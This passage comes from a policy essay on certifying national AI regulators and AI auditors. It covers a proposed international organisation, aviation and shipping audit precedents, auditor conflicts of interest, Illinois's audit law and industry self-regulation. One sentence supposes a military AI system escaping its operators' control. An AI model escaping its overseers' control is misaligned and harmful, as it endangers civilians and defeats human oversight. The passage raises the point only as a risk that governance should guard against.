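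### How the IAIO would work

The IAIO would write its standards with national regulators and companies. Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which every country would have to issue three kinds of licence. The first would be for developing or deploying a frontier model trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of New York's threshold. The second would be for companies that train large models, which would have to show that they had good security and had followed the rules in the past. The third would be for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These data centres would have to turn away unlicensed customers and report anyone training a frontier model, so that the regulator could check what developers told it.

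Before certifying a country, the IAIO would check that the country had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. A small country could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, though the country would still have to impose any penalties. That would be cheaper than building its own agency, but the IAIO would then be auditing its own work when it certified the country.

Trade restrictions would put pressure on countries to get certified. Certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to them. In a stronger version of the plan, a country would have to write these bans into its own law to get a certificate. Governments normally have to agree to punish each offender, and each hopes that others will bear the cost. Under this rule, the punishment would happen unless governments organised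 to prevent it. Trager and colleagues concede that the stronger version would be harder to launch, and that it might collapse if a few large markets left.

The Millennium Project also wants to certify national regulation, but its plan differs on most points.

| | Trager and colleagues | Millennium Project |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Civilian frontier models | Civilian AGI |
| What the certificate covers | A country's AI laws and its ability to enforce them | A country's procedure for licensing AGI, and perhaps each licence |
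| Source of the requirements | New standards that the IAIO writes with regulators and companies | Existing principles and standards, such as those of UNESCO, the OECD, ISO and IEEE |
| Who examines companies | The national regulator, or the IAIO if the country asks | A national agency, authorised outsiders and embedded software, with random access to code for the UN |
| Penalty | Certified countries refuse AI products from the uncertified country and may withhold chips from it | Governments and the UN cut off chips or electricity to serious repeat offenders |
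| Type of institution | A nonprofit, a public-private partnership or a UN body | A UN agency |

Access to code is the most important difference. Trager and colleagues expect that international inspectors who examined the most advanced companies would spread those companies' secrets, so in their plan the national regulator is a "firewall" between the companies and the IAIO. They suggest that a country could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason for it, much as governments give the IAEA intelligence without naming their sources. Other countries might reasonably object to an expensive rule that nobody will explain. Because of the firewall, the IAIO could also find out how many experts had reviewed Heron and how long they took, but it would struggle to tell whether they had reached the right decision.

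*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts possible bodies into four models. A Commission on Frontier AI would look for scientific agreement, as the UN's panel now does. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give underserved countries access to advanced systems, and an AI Safety Project would bring researchers together with the computing power and models they need. The IAIO resembles the remaining model, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Trager is an author of both papers, which explains the resemblance.

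Ho and colleagues see audits of countries as a middle option between letting countries report on themselves and sending inspectors into data centres. They expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. They also suggest that access to the Collaborative's technology could persuade countries to take part. This incentive would matter most to countries with no AI industry, because they would have few exports to lose by staying out.

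### Aviation

Trager and colleagues base their plan on three existing systems. The closest is that of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that has audited governments since 1999 and does not audit airlines. According to ICAO, it has covered 187 countries. Its auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024, on matters such as aviation law, the training of inspectors and the handling of safety problems. A country's score is

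satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100.

A country that satisfies the auditors on 450 of 600 applicable questions scores 75%. Because every question has the same weight, a country could score well without being able to ground an unsafe airline. ICAO deals with this by issuing a "significant safety concern" when a country lets someone keep operating below the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk. It sends the technical details to all its members, who decide for themselves how to respond.

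The United States makes its own assessments of foreign aviation regulators against ICAO's standards. In May 2021 its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that Mexico's regulator did not meet them. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones, and Delta had to stop selling seats on Aeromexico's flights under its own code, according to AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico’s Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021). The FAA sent experts to help and restored Mexico's top safety rating in September 2023, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). Limiting access to a rich market and providing technical help did bring the regulator up to standard, but it took more than two years.

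The broader evidence is less impressive. In ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, the average score of 159 countries rises from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. Most of the gain came from what countries had set up, such as laws, agencies and trained staff, where scores rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points. Scores for issuing licences, inspecting operators and resolving safety problems rose by only about 3.7 points. ICAO also compared 89 audits with the same country's previous audit, and scores had risen in 50 and fallen in 39.

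Fatal accidents have become rarer since the audits began, despite heavier traffic, but ICAO attributes part of the decline to better technology and other safety measures. Trager and colleagues cite a fall from 41 accidents in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers were thousands of times higher by then. This longer decline is evidence for aviation regulation in general, since there were no audits for the first 55 of those years.

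### Shipping and money laundering

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) does the same kind of work for shipping. Its auditors check whether a country has put the IMO's treaties into law and enforces them on ships that fly its flag. They also check how the country supervises the private firms that survey ships on its behalf, which is relevant to AI because national regulators would probably rely on outside evaluators too. Under the rules in IMO (2025), a country has up to three years to correct its failings. Other members see the findings, but the public gets the full reports only if the country agreed to this before the audit. Otherwise, the public gets a chart of the country's overall performance.

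Port authorities impose the penalty. Their inspectors can detain a ship, and the main authorities single out flags with many defects and detentions, according to the *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table 2025/2026* (2026). The Tokyo MOU's *Flag Performance List*, compiled by port authorities in the Asia-Pacific region, ranks flags by this record. From 2022 to 2024, inspectors detained ships flying Cameroon's flag 39 times in 145 inspections. Such inspections check a country's regulation against the condition of its ships, and something similar is possible for AI. If Britain's AISI tested models from many countries and kept finding weak safeguards in those from one country, that would be a reason to doubt that country's regulator, even if its laws looked good.

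It is too early to know whether the IMO's audits have improved compliance. They became compulsory in 2016, and the IMO has since audited 168 members once each. The IMO's *Analysis of consolidated audit summary reports (CASR)*, which covers 82 of these audits, found recurring failures to put the treaties into effect. The second round, which starts in July 2027, will allow the first comparison between audits of the same members.

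The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded, deals with money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its assessors check whether a country has adopted 40 recommendations and, separately, whether its system achieves 11 practical outcomes. The FATF puts countries with weak measures on a public "grey" or "black" list. It cannot fine anyone, but foreign banks check payments from a listed country more closely, which makes business there slower and more expensive.

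According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with the 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This is a much larger improvement than ICAO's, but they warn that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so it is unclear whether the new rules have reduced it. The lists may also not be the only reason countries adopt the rules. Ho and colleagues note that many countries outside the FATF adopt its standards because they consider them in their own interest.

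### A country that fails its audit

Suppose a country called Velmark is home to the developer of a frontier model called Tern. Velmark has an excellent AI law but only five inspectors, who have approved every application within a week. They let the developer release Tern even though the model had failed a test of its safeguards. Velmark might still score 85%, because most of the questions concern its law and its agency. The IAIO ignores the score, gives Velmark six months to hire more inspectors and review Tern's licence, and withdraws the certificate when Velmark does neither.

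Tern's developer immediately loses its customers in certified countries and its supply of new chips, but it can still sell at home and use the chips it has. It may also decide to train its next model abroad, because the import rule proposed by Trager and colleagues depends on where a model was trained. If the developer chose a country with a strict regulator, the scheme would have worked. It could also look for the most lenient country that still had a certificate, as shipowners do when they choose a flag, and the scheme would then depend heavily on the minimum standards for certification.

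Other companies in Velmark also suffer. A firm that sells software for spotting crop diseases loses its foreign customers, even though it has never trained a frontier model. This is unfair to the firm, but it gives Velmark's whole AI industry a reason to press the government for better inspectors. Mexico's airlines were in a similar position in 2021.

The effects on customers are harder to contain. A Kenyan hospital that uses Tern to summarise patient records has to switch to another model and check the new model's work from scratch. The import ban also covers goods whose supply chains include such AI, and a German carmaker may have used Tern to write its brake software. Customs officers can inspect the car but cannot tell which model wrote the code, so they would have to rely on the carmaker's word. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.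 The forestry industry solves a similar problem by certifying every company that handles the wood, which would be an enormous task for software.

The FAA's treatment of Mexico suggests a milder penalty. Certified countries could let existing customers keep the current version of Tern but refuse any new model from Velmark. The hospital would have time to switch, and the penalty would still hurt a frontier developer within months, when its rivals released their next models. There would have to be an exception for a model that was itself dangerous, which regulators would want to withdraw at once.

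Under the stronger version of the plan, a certified neighbour that keeps buying Tern breaks a condition of its own certificate. The IAIO would have to withdraw that certificate too, and ask the neighbour's trading partners to cut it off. A small neighbour would probably give in, but if the neighbour were one of the world's largest markets, other governments might prefer to leave the IAIO.

The plan's main weakness is that few countries could realistically impose the penalty on the United States if its AI regulation failed an audit. In aviation, the United States had power over Mexico because Mexican airlines needed American routes. In frontier AI, the United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, is a huge market, and is the leading designer of AI chips. Aviation offers little guidance on how a failed US audit would play out, because ICAO found no significant safety concerns when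 it audited the FAA, as The Air Current reported. The IAIO's certificate would therefore have most force against countries like Velmark, which have one good developer and depend on foreign chips and customers.

### Trade law, purchasing, insurance and liability

Trager and colleagues rely on trade partly because a study of treaties found that those with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. The study does not prove that an import ban would make an AI agreement work, because governments may attach trade rules mainly to subjects on which they already agree. But the FAA's experience with Mexico also suggests that trade rules help.

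Velmark could challenge the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO rules let countries restrict trade to protect life, health or their essential security, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as an excuse to protect their own companies. A WTO panel would judge whether the ban was necessary by considering how important the ban's aim was, how much the ban contributed to it, how far it restricted trade and whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think that well-designed controls would probably pass.

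The last question seems the hardest for the defenders. Velmark would argue that other countries could test Tern instead of banning every AI product from Velmark, including the software for crop diseases. They would have to reply that tests can miss dangers that only a regulator with access to the developer could find. That is a good argument for banning frontier models but not the crop software, so a ban limited to frontier models would be easier to defend.

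The IAIO could supply the international standards that the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade favours. However, the agreement defines an international body as one that is open to at least all WTO members. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries might found the IAIO and admit others later, and a closed group's standards might not count as international. The agreement covers only goods, and a model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, which comes under different rules.

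Public purchasing would be an easier place to start. A government could refuse to buy AI from uncertified countries for its own hospitals, schools and offices. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers does not apply to what governments specify for their own use, and its separate agreement on purchasing binds only the countries that have signed it. A purchasing rule would not cover private customers, but large public contracts might be enough to make Velmark take certification seriously.

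Insurance would probably help less. An insurer that covers a hospital wants to know how often Tern makes mistakes with patient records, and a certificate for Velmark's regulator doesn't include that information. An insurer might charge more to cover AI from a country whose regulator is uncertified, since nobody reliable has checked the AI, but a certificate for the system itself would be more useful to the insurer.

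Trager and colleagues want legislators to create new penalties for irresponsible development and release, because people harmed by AI may struggle to establish even a right to sue under existing American law. Courts could also treat the use of AI from an uncertified country as a sign of carelessness, which would encourage companies to check for certification. But developers should not be able to use a country's certificate as a defence, because a competent regulator can still license a bad model.

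### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the kind of law that the IAIO would examine. It is the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, and it covers developers of the same size as New York's RAISE Act does. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law.

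Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

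The IAIO would probably approve of the audits but find fault with other parts of Illinois's rules. Illinois lets each developer set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so an auditor could confirm that a company had followed a weak framework. The state does not license individual models or data centres. From 2027 a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it operates in Illinois, but this is closer to registration than to a licence. State officials can ask for the auditor's report, but the developer may redact that copy too. Officials do get confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models the developer uses internally.

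Penalties are also low. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law's strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine for breaching them would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Members of the public cannot sue under the law.

One section of the law resembles jurisdictional certification on a small scale. Illinois will list federal rules that are at least roughly as strict as its own, including on independent audits. A developer that follows the listed rules will count as complying with the state's law, but if it breaks them, it also breaks the state's law. Countries could recognise one another's AI regulation in this way even without an IAIO, though each would have to assess all the others.

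The IAIO would certify countries, and Illinois cannot represent the United States. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed any state regulation of AI developers. Still, the law could affect most of the American AI industry, because it applies to companies that offer their models in Illinois as well as those based there. A California developer will have to accept an annual audit or stop offering its models in Illinois. The IAIO's import rules would work the same way but apply to countries.

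### Open weights and military systems

Import bans cannot stop downloads. If Tern's developer published the model's weights, people anywhere could copy them, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Hospitals and carmakers in certified countries would mostly obey the ban, but criminals would ignore it. Regulators would therefore have to act before publication. The licences that Trager and colleagues propose would let a regulator require security measures against unauthorised copying. A regulator could go further and forbid developers from publishing the weights of dangerous models.

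Certifying national regulators would not help if a capable developer worked in an uncertified country. Certified countries could still refuse to sell chips to that country, but this becomes less effective as training costs fall. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and many more developers could afford it. Certification could delay the spread of a dangerous capability, perhaps for long enough to prepare defences, but could not prevent it.

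Both plans also exempt military systems. Trager and colleagues exclude AI built under a government's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military and intelligence work. They argue that private companies do most frontier development, that the serious risks will probably appear first in the private sector, and that arms control would take much longer to negotiate. Illinois makes a related exception by excluding "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk.

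The exemption would be easy to abuse. Velmark could declare Tern's next training run a military project, and neither its own inspectors nor the IAIO's auditors would see it. The developer would need a civilian licence before selling the model, but training and internal testing are also risky, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. A certifier could reduce the abuse by requiring a licence for every large training run on a commercial company's premises, whoever the customer was. Governments would resist this requirement for secret projects, and it would not cover models that armed forces trained in their own data centres.

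Civil aviation has the same gap, because ICAO's rules do not cover air forces. The rules still make passengers safer, since a badly maintained fighter mostly endangers its own crew. A military AI system that escaped its operators' control could do as much harm to civilians as a commercial one, so exempting military AI is more dangerous than exempting military aircraft.

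## Keeping the certifier independent of the companies

Somebody has to examine the developer, whether a certificate covers a model like Heron or the work of a national regulator. In most existing schemes, the developer chooses and pays the certifier, which creates a conflict of interest. The conflict is worse in frontier AI because there are so few developers that a certifier could lose a large part of its income by offending one. Most people who know how to test frontier models also work, or used to work, for the companies that build them.

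Suppose a certifier charges Heron's developer $2 million a year and expects to keep the client for five years. Refusing the certificate could cost it $10 million. If it passes a dangerous model instead, there might be a 5% chance that anyone traces the failure back to it, at a cost of $100 million in damages and lost business. That is an expected loss of only $5 million. Refusing pays only if

*p* × *L* > *f* × *n*,

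where *p* is the chance of exposure, *L* is the loss that follows, *f* is the yearly fee and *n* is the number of years the certifier expects to keep the client. Many certifiers would refuse anyway, but a scheme should not depend on their doing so.

### The breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. At least 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's quality system since 1997, which allowed the company to put the CE marking on its products.

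TÜV visited the factory eight times in about a decade, always with notice. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that his staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. TÜV never examined PIP's purchase records, which would have shown that the company was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. It also never had finished implants tested. French regulators discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison.

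The main safeguards missing were unannounced inspections and a duty to test the product. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to do either under the law of the time, though they had to act if they saw signs of a problem. Even if TÜV never knowingly protected a client, it had a commercial reason not to go further than the law required. A certifier that chose to make expensive surprise visits would have had to charge more than its competitors, and PIP could have gone to one of them. The EU has since required unannounced audits for such devices at least once every five years.

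### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. In 2009 Boeing joined an arrangement under which it selected these employees and they reported to its managers. Many of their predecessors had reported directly to the FAA. An FAA office with about 45 staff supervised the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who took part. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated the approval of 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

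The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Late in development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training.

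The FAA had to delegate, since it could never have hired enough engineers to check every part of every airliner, but it didn't adequately protect the employees doing this work for it. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators obtained, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA also had too few experts of its own to notice that MCAS had become more dangerous and take back the work. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the selection of these employees and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

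The two cases call for different remedies because PIP deceived an outsider who saw too little, while Boeing's representatives could see a great deal but depended on Boeing for their careers. An AI certifier could have both problems if it had enough access to learn a developer's secrets but the developer chose when and what it could examine.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

The best evidence on paying auditors differently comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories, some of which stayed under this ordinary system. Their auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% actually did. For the other factories, the researchers chose the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and sent people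 to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed all these things at once, so we can't tell from it which mattered most. Chimney smoke can also be measured again quickly, whereas repeating METR's autumn study of Anthropic would take a small team eleven weeks and require the same access. Still, the size of the effect is a good reason not to let AI developers choose their certifiers.

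Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pool for AI, in which frontier companies would pay into a common fund that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, would help to start. Because the certifier's income would no longer depend on one client, *f* × *n* would shrink. But the Forum's founders are Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so a certifier that offended all of them could still lose its funding. A compulsory levy paid to a public body would be safer but would require a law.

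Random assignment would prevent developers from choosing a lenient certifier. It works best when there are many competent certifiers, but few are competent to certify frontier models. Each new team would also have to learn how the company works, and more outsiders would know its secrets. Assigning a certifier at random for three years and then replacing it would keep most of the benefit with fewer new teams.

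The certifier could test an AI company's model without notice or a visit by opening ordinary customer accounts under other names, so that the developer could not prepare a special version. It would still sometimes need to visit the offices unannounced to read internal records or check which model the staff were using. The company would have to let the inspectors in, even on the day of a secret launch.

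Making certifiers liable for carelessness raises *L*. In the PIP case, Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim against TÜV in 2017, while a Paris appeals court found the company negligent in 2021, more than a decade after the fraud came to light. IEEE disclaims all liability for its AI certificates, so a buyer who relies on one has little hope of compensation. However, an AI disaster could cost far more than any certifier owns. Unlimited liability would drive out small nonprofits like METR, or lead certifiers to promise so little that nobody could sue them. Capping liability and requiring insurance would be more practical.

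Auditing offers a precedent for cooling-off periods. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, and several of Enron's finance staff had come from Andersen. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients. It also required a one-year gap before someone who had worked on a company's audit could become one of its top finance executives, unless the company changed auditors. A similar gap for AI would remove some of the best evaluators from a very small workforce. It also would not cover people who left a developer years ago but still own its shares, so certifiers should require staff to sell them.

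Publishing full reports would let other experts find a certifier's mistakes, which raises *p*, but it would also expose the developer's secrets. The certifier could instead publish its conclusions and a list of what it had withheld, and give the full report to a regulator. It should also publish refusals and abandoned applications. Otherwise a developer could apply to four certifiers, fail three times and announce only the fourth result.

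### The White House agreement

The companies' latest promises do not settle most of this. President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their frontier models' capabilities and alignment, give the responsible staff enough authority, submit to outside assessment and have an independent committee of the board review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

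Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to each hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December. They also agreed to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. These deadlines are still voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. According to Ji, the "critical areas" that the controls must cover are also not fully defined.

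A company that promised outside auditing could keep its promise by hiring a firm for two weeks or by giving outsiders permanent access to its systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that could withstand deliberate deception. It also finds that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors who make extensive use of non-public information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also found that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time. Compliance would be much easier to check if an agreement named a minimum level of assurance instead of just requiring an auditor.

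Some auditors want stricter rules themselves. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai, who runs Schellman, the firm that issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, asks who will audit the auditors. Both commentaries come from firms that could gain business from stricter rules, but their argument is sound, and the Gujarat auditors are an example of what happens without them.

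### The experts' letter

A week before the White House agreement, more than 100 AI experts and evaluators made a more demanding proposal in an open letter coordinated by the AI Evaluator Forum. They called on all frontier companies to embed outside organisations that would assess the risks of AI from within. The signatories included Stuart Russell, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, according to Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026).

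The letter requires, at a minimum, that evaluators be meaningfully independent, have full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. It also requires companies to protect them from retaliation and give them the same access as senior employees. These conditions would avoid Boeing's arrangement, in which the people inside the company owed their careers to it. But the letter would apparently allow a fixed fee from the developer, so an evaluator could still hope for another contract. It also relies on companies to invite the evaluators in.

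Editorial control would need a careful definition. An evaluator with full control over the wording of its conclusions could still be unable to justify them after redactions like those in METR's study of Anthropic. The signatories did not present their plan as a substitute for regulation, and their letter calls embedded evaluations "a complement to, rather than a replacement for" other outside oversight.

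### A self-regulator for frontier AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

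The companies first wanted the government to take part. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the idea, and a draft executive order then stalled. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" by the end of the year or early in 2027. It does not appear to have started work by early December.

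Most details come from anonymous sources. The fullest account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' earlier promises into specific standards and set qualifications for auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, already does some of this work, but some planners thought the centre had too few resources.

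Membership was also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face assessment in the first round, but might later if their models reached a threshold that the Authority would set. The possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, although the planners had not yet approached everyone on their list. If she accepted, she would advise the body that decided whether METR was qualified to audit, so she would have to stay out of that decision.

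Like FINRA, the Authority would be private and funded by industry, but FINRA gets its power from the law and from a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly every broker that deals with the public | Undecided |
| Rules | Most need the SEC's approval | No government approval |
| Examination | Its staff inspect firms and can demand records | Would support outside testing; its own role is undecided |
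| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then to federal courts | Not set out |

If a broker refuses to hand over its records, FINRA can suspend or expel it. The broker cannot resign and stay in business, because federal law requires it to belong to FINRA, so being expelled is like losing its licence. The SEC can change FINRA's rules or remove its officials. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably could not exercise such power without government supervision.

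Even this arrangement can fail. FINRA found in a 2009 review that it had received several warnings about the financier Allen Stanford between 2003 and 2005, years before his $7 billion fraud collapsed. But FINRA at least had the power to act on them. If the Standards Authority expelled Heron's developer, the company could still sell Heron.

State law could give the Authority some of the legal force it lacks. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and it could decide to accept only auditors that the Authority has qualified. The state would then need to supervise the Authority, because otherwise three large developers could decide who may audit their competitors.

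### What industry could do well

Companies can move faster than standards committees. Three developers with similar testing teams could agree on a method in a few months. They also have the models, the records and the engineers. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko notes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, which makes the companies' knowledge more valuable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the White House agreement in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

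American nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each one. Its members knew that another accident anywhere could shut down all their plants. AI developers may see a similar shared risk after the break-in at Hugging Face. But most electricity companies at the time had local monopolies and could share their methods without losing customers. AI developers compete with one another, so OpenAI would probably not want Google's engineers to inspect its next model.

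A public regulator also backed the nuclear institute. In 1988 two top executives at Philadelphia Electric left after the institute criticised how the company ran its Peach Bottom plant. By then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had shut the plant down because its operators had been sleeping on duty.

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker sanctions. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American manufacturers set up Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes of conduct. The business scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. The programme had no outside audits in those years and expelled nobody for breaking the codes, so companies could join to improve their reputation while changing very little. The White House agreement includes auditors,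 but it has no penalties either.

An industry body can also harm its members' rivals. In the 1970s a company called Hydrolevel sold a new safety device for boilers. An executive of its leading competitor sat on the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code, and he helped draft a letter suggesting that such a device was unsafe. The committee's chairman had the society send it out, and the competitor's salesmen showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under competition law. A Standards Authority could do similar damage by setting a test that suited its founders' models, or by requiring safeguards that only a company running a model on its own servers could provide. 李 reports that some people in the industry already fear that developers of open models will be shut out.

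The Carnegie Council's rule that companies may advise but not make final decisions would prevent much of this. National bodies at ISO also dilute company influence somewhat. The Standards Authority, however, would start with three companies writing the rules for their own products. The companies could supply the test methods, the access and most of the money, while independent members choose the auditors and set the pass marks. A public authority would still have to impose penalties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that such design choices would decide whether a FINRA for AI could work, but two months later the plan no longer included a regulator.

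The American government has a way to check private auditors. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency in June 2026 to develop a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Government testers could use some of that time to repeat a few of an auditor's tests, as Duflo's team did with chimney readings. An auditor who expected this would have more reason to be honest. But De Mooy describes the framework as secretive, so the public might never learn which auditors had failed the check.

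## Winning the consent of governments

Only a government can order a developer to admit inspectors or keep its model off the market, so an international certifier would have to get these powers from governments. Its founders would have to decide whether to create it by treaty or by resolution, whether to include all states or only a few willing ones, and whether to set up a new organisation or use an existing one. These choices affect how soon the body could start, how many countries would accept its decisions, and how much access it would have to the few companies, most of them American, that build frontier models.

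### Treaty or resolution

A treaty could oblige the United States to let foreign inspectors into OpenAI, but treaties are slow. Even the IAEA's statute, which was quick for a treaty, came into force in July 1957, more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953.

Treaties can also require very little. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. However, the treaty exempts national security, leaves each country to decide how to apply it to private companies, and creates no inspectorate.

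The UN General Assembly can set up a body by resolution, without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. But states and companies don't have to give such a body any information, and even resolutions take time. Members of the UN's scientific panel took office 17 months after world leaders promised to create it.

One compromise is a treaty with annexes that are easier to change than the main text. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends a single framework instrument with annexes, including a common system for evaluating frontier models. Members of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer can already vote to tighten limits on the chemicals it covers, and the new limits bind every member without another ratification. An AI treaty could put its tests and capability thresholds in an annex that members could change the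 same way. But legislatures might hesitate to accept limits that others will set later, and in the United States, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve the treaty.

### All states or a willing few

A body open to every state has the best claim to speak for the world, but it has to accommodate members that want it to be weaker. A small group can move faster and let others join later. In January 2009, after years of German lobbying, 75 states signed the statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency. It came into force within eighteen months, and about 170 countries eventually joined, including China and the United States, although Trump ordered the United States to withdraw in January 2026. But the agency mostly gives advice and collects statistics, so joining commits a government to little. An AI observatory could grow this way more easily than a certifier that might reject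 a member's most valuable product.

The group also needs some power over developers based elsewhere, which a large market provides. This is why the European Commission can fine American companies without the US government's approval. A group of countries with small markets would depend on the companies' goodwill.

### A new body or an existing one

An existing organisation has staff, premises and members, but its mandate was written for something else. The Financial Stability Board is a useful compromise between adapting an existing organisation and creating a new one. G20 leaders created it in London in April 2009, during the financial crisis, by enlarging an older forum that the Bank for International Settlements hosted in Basel. It needed no treaty and started work almost immediately. It coordinates financial rules, and its members review how well the others apply them.

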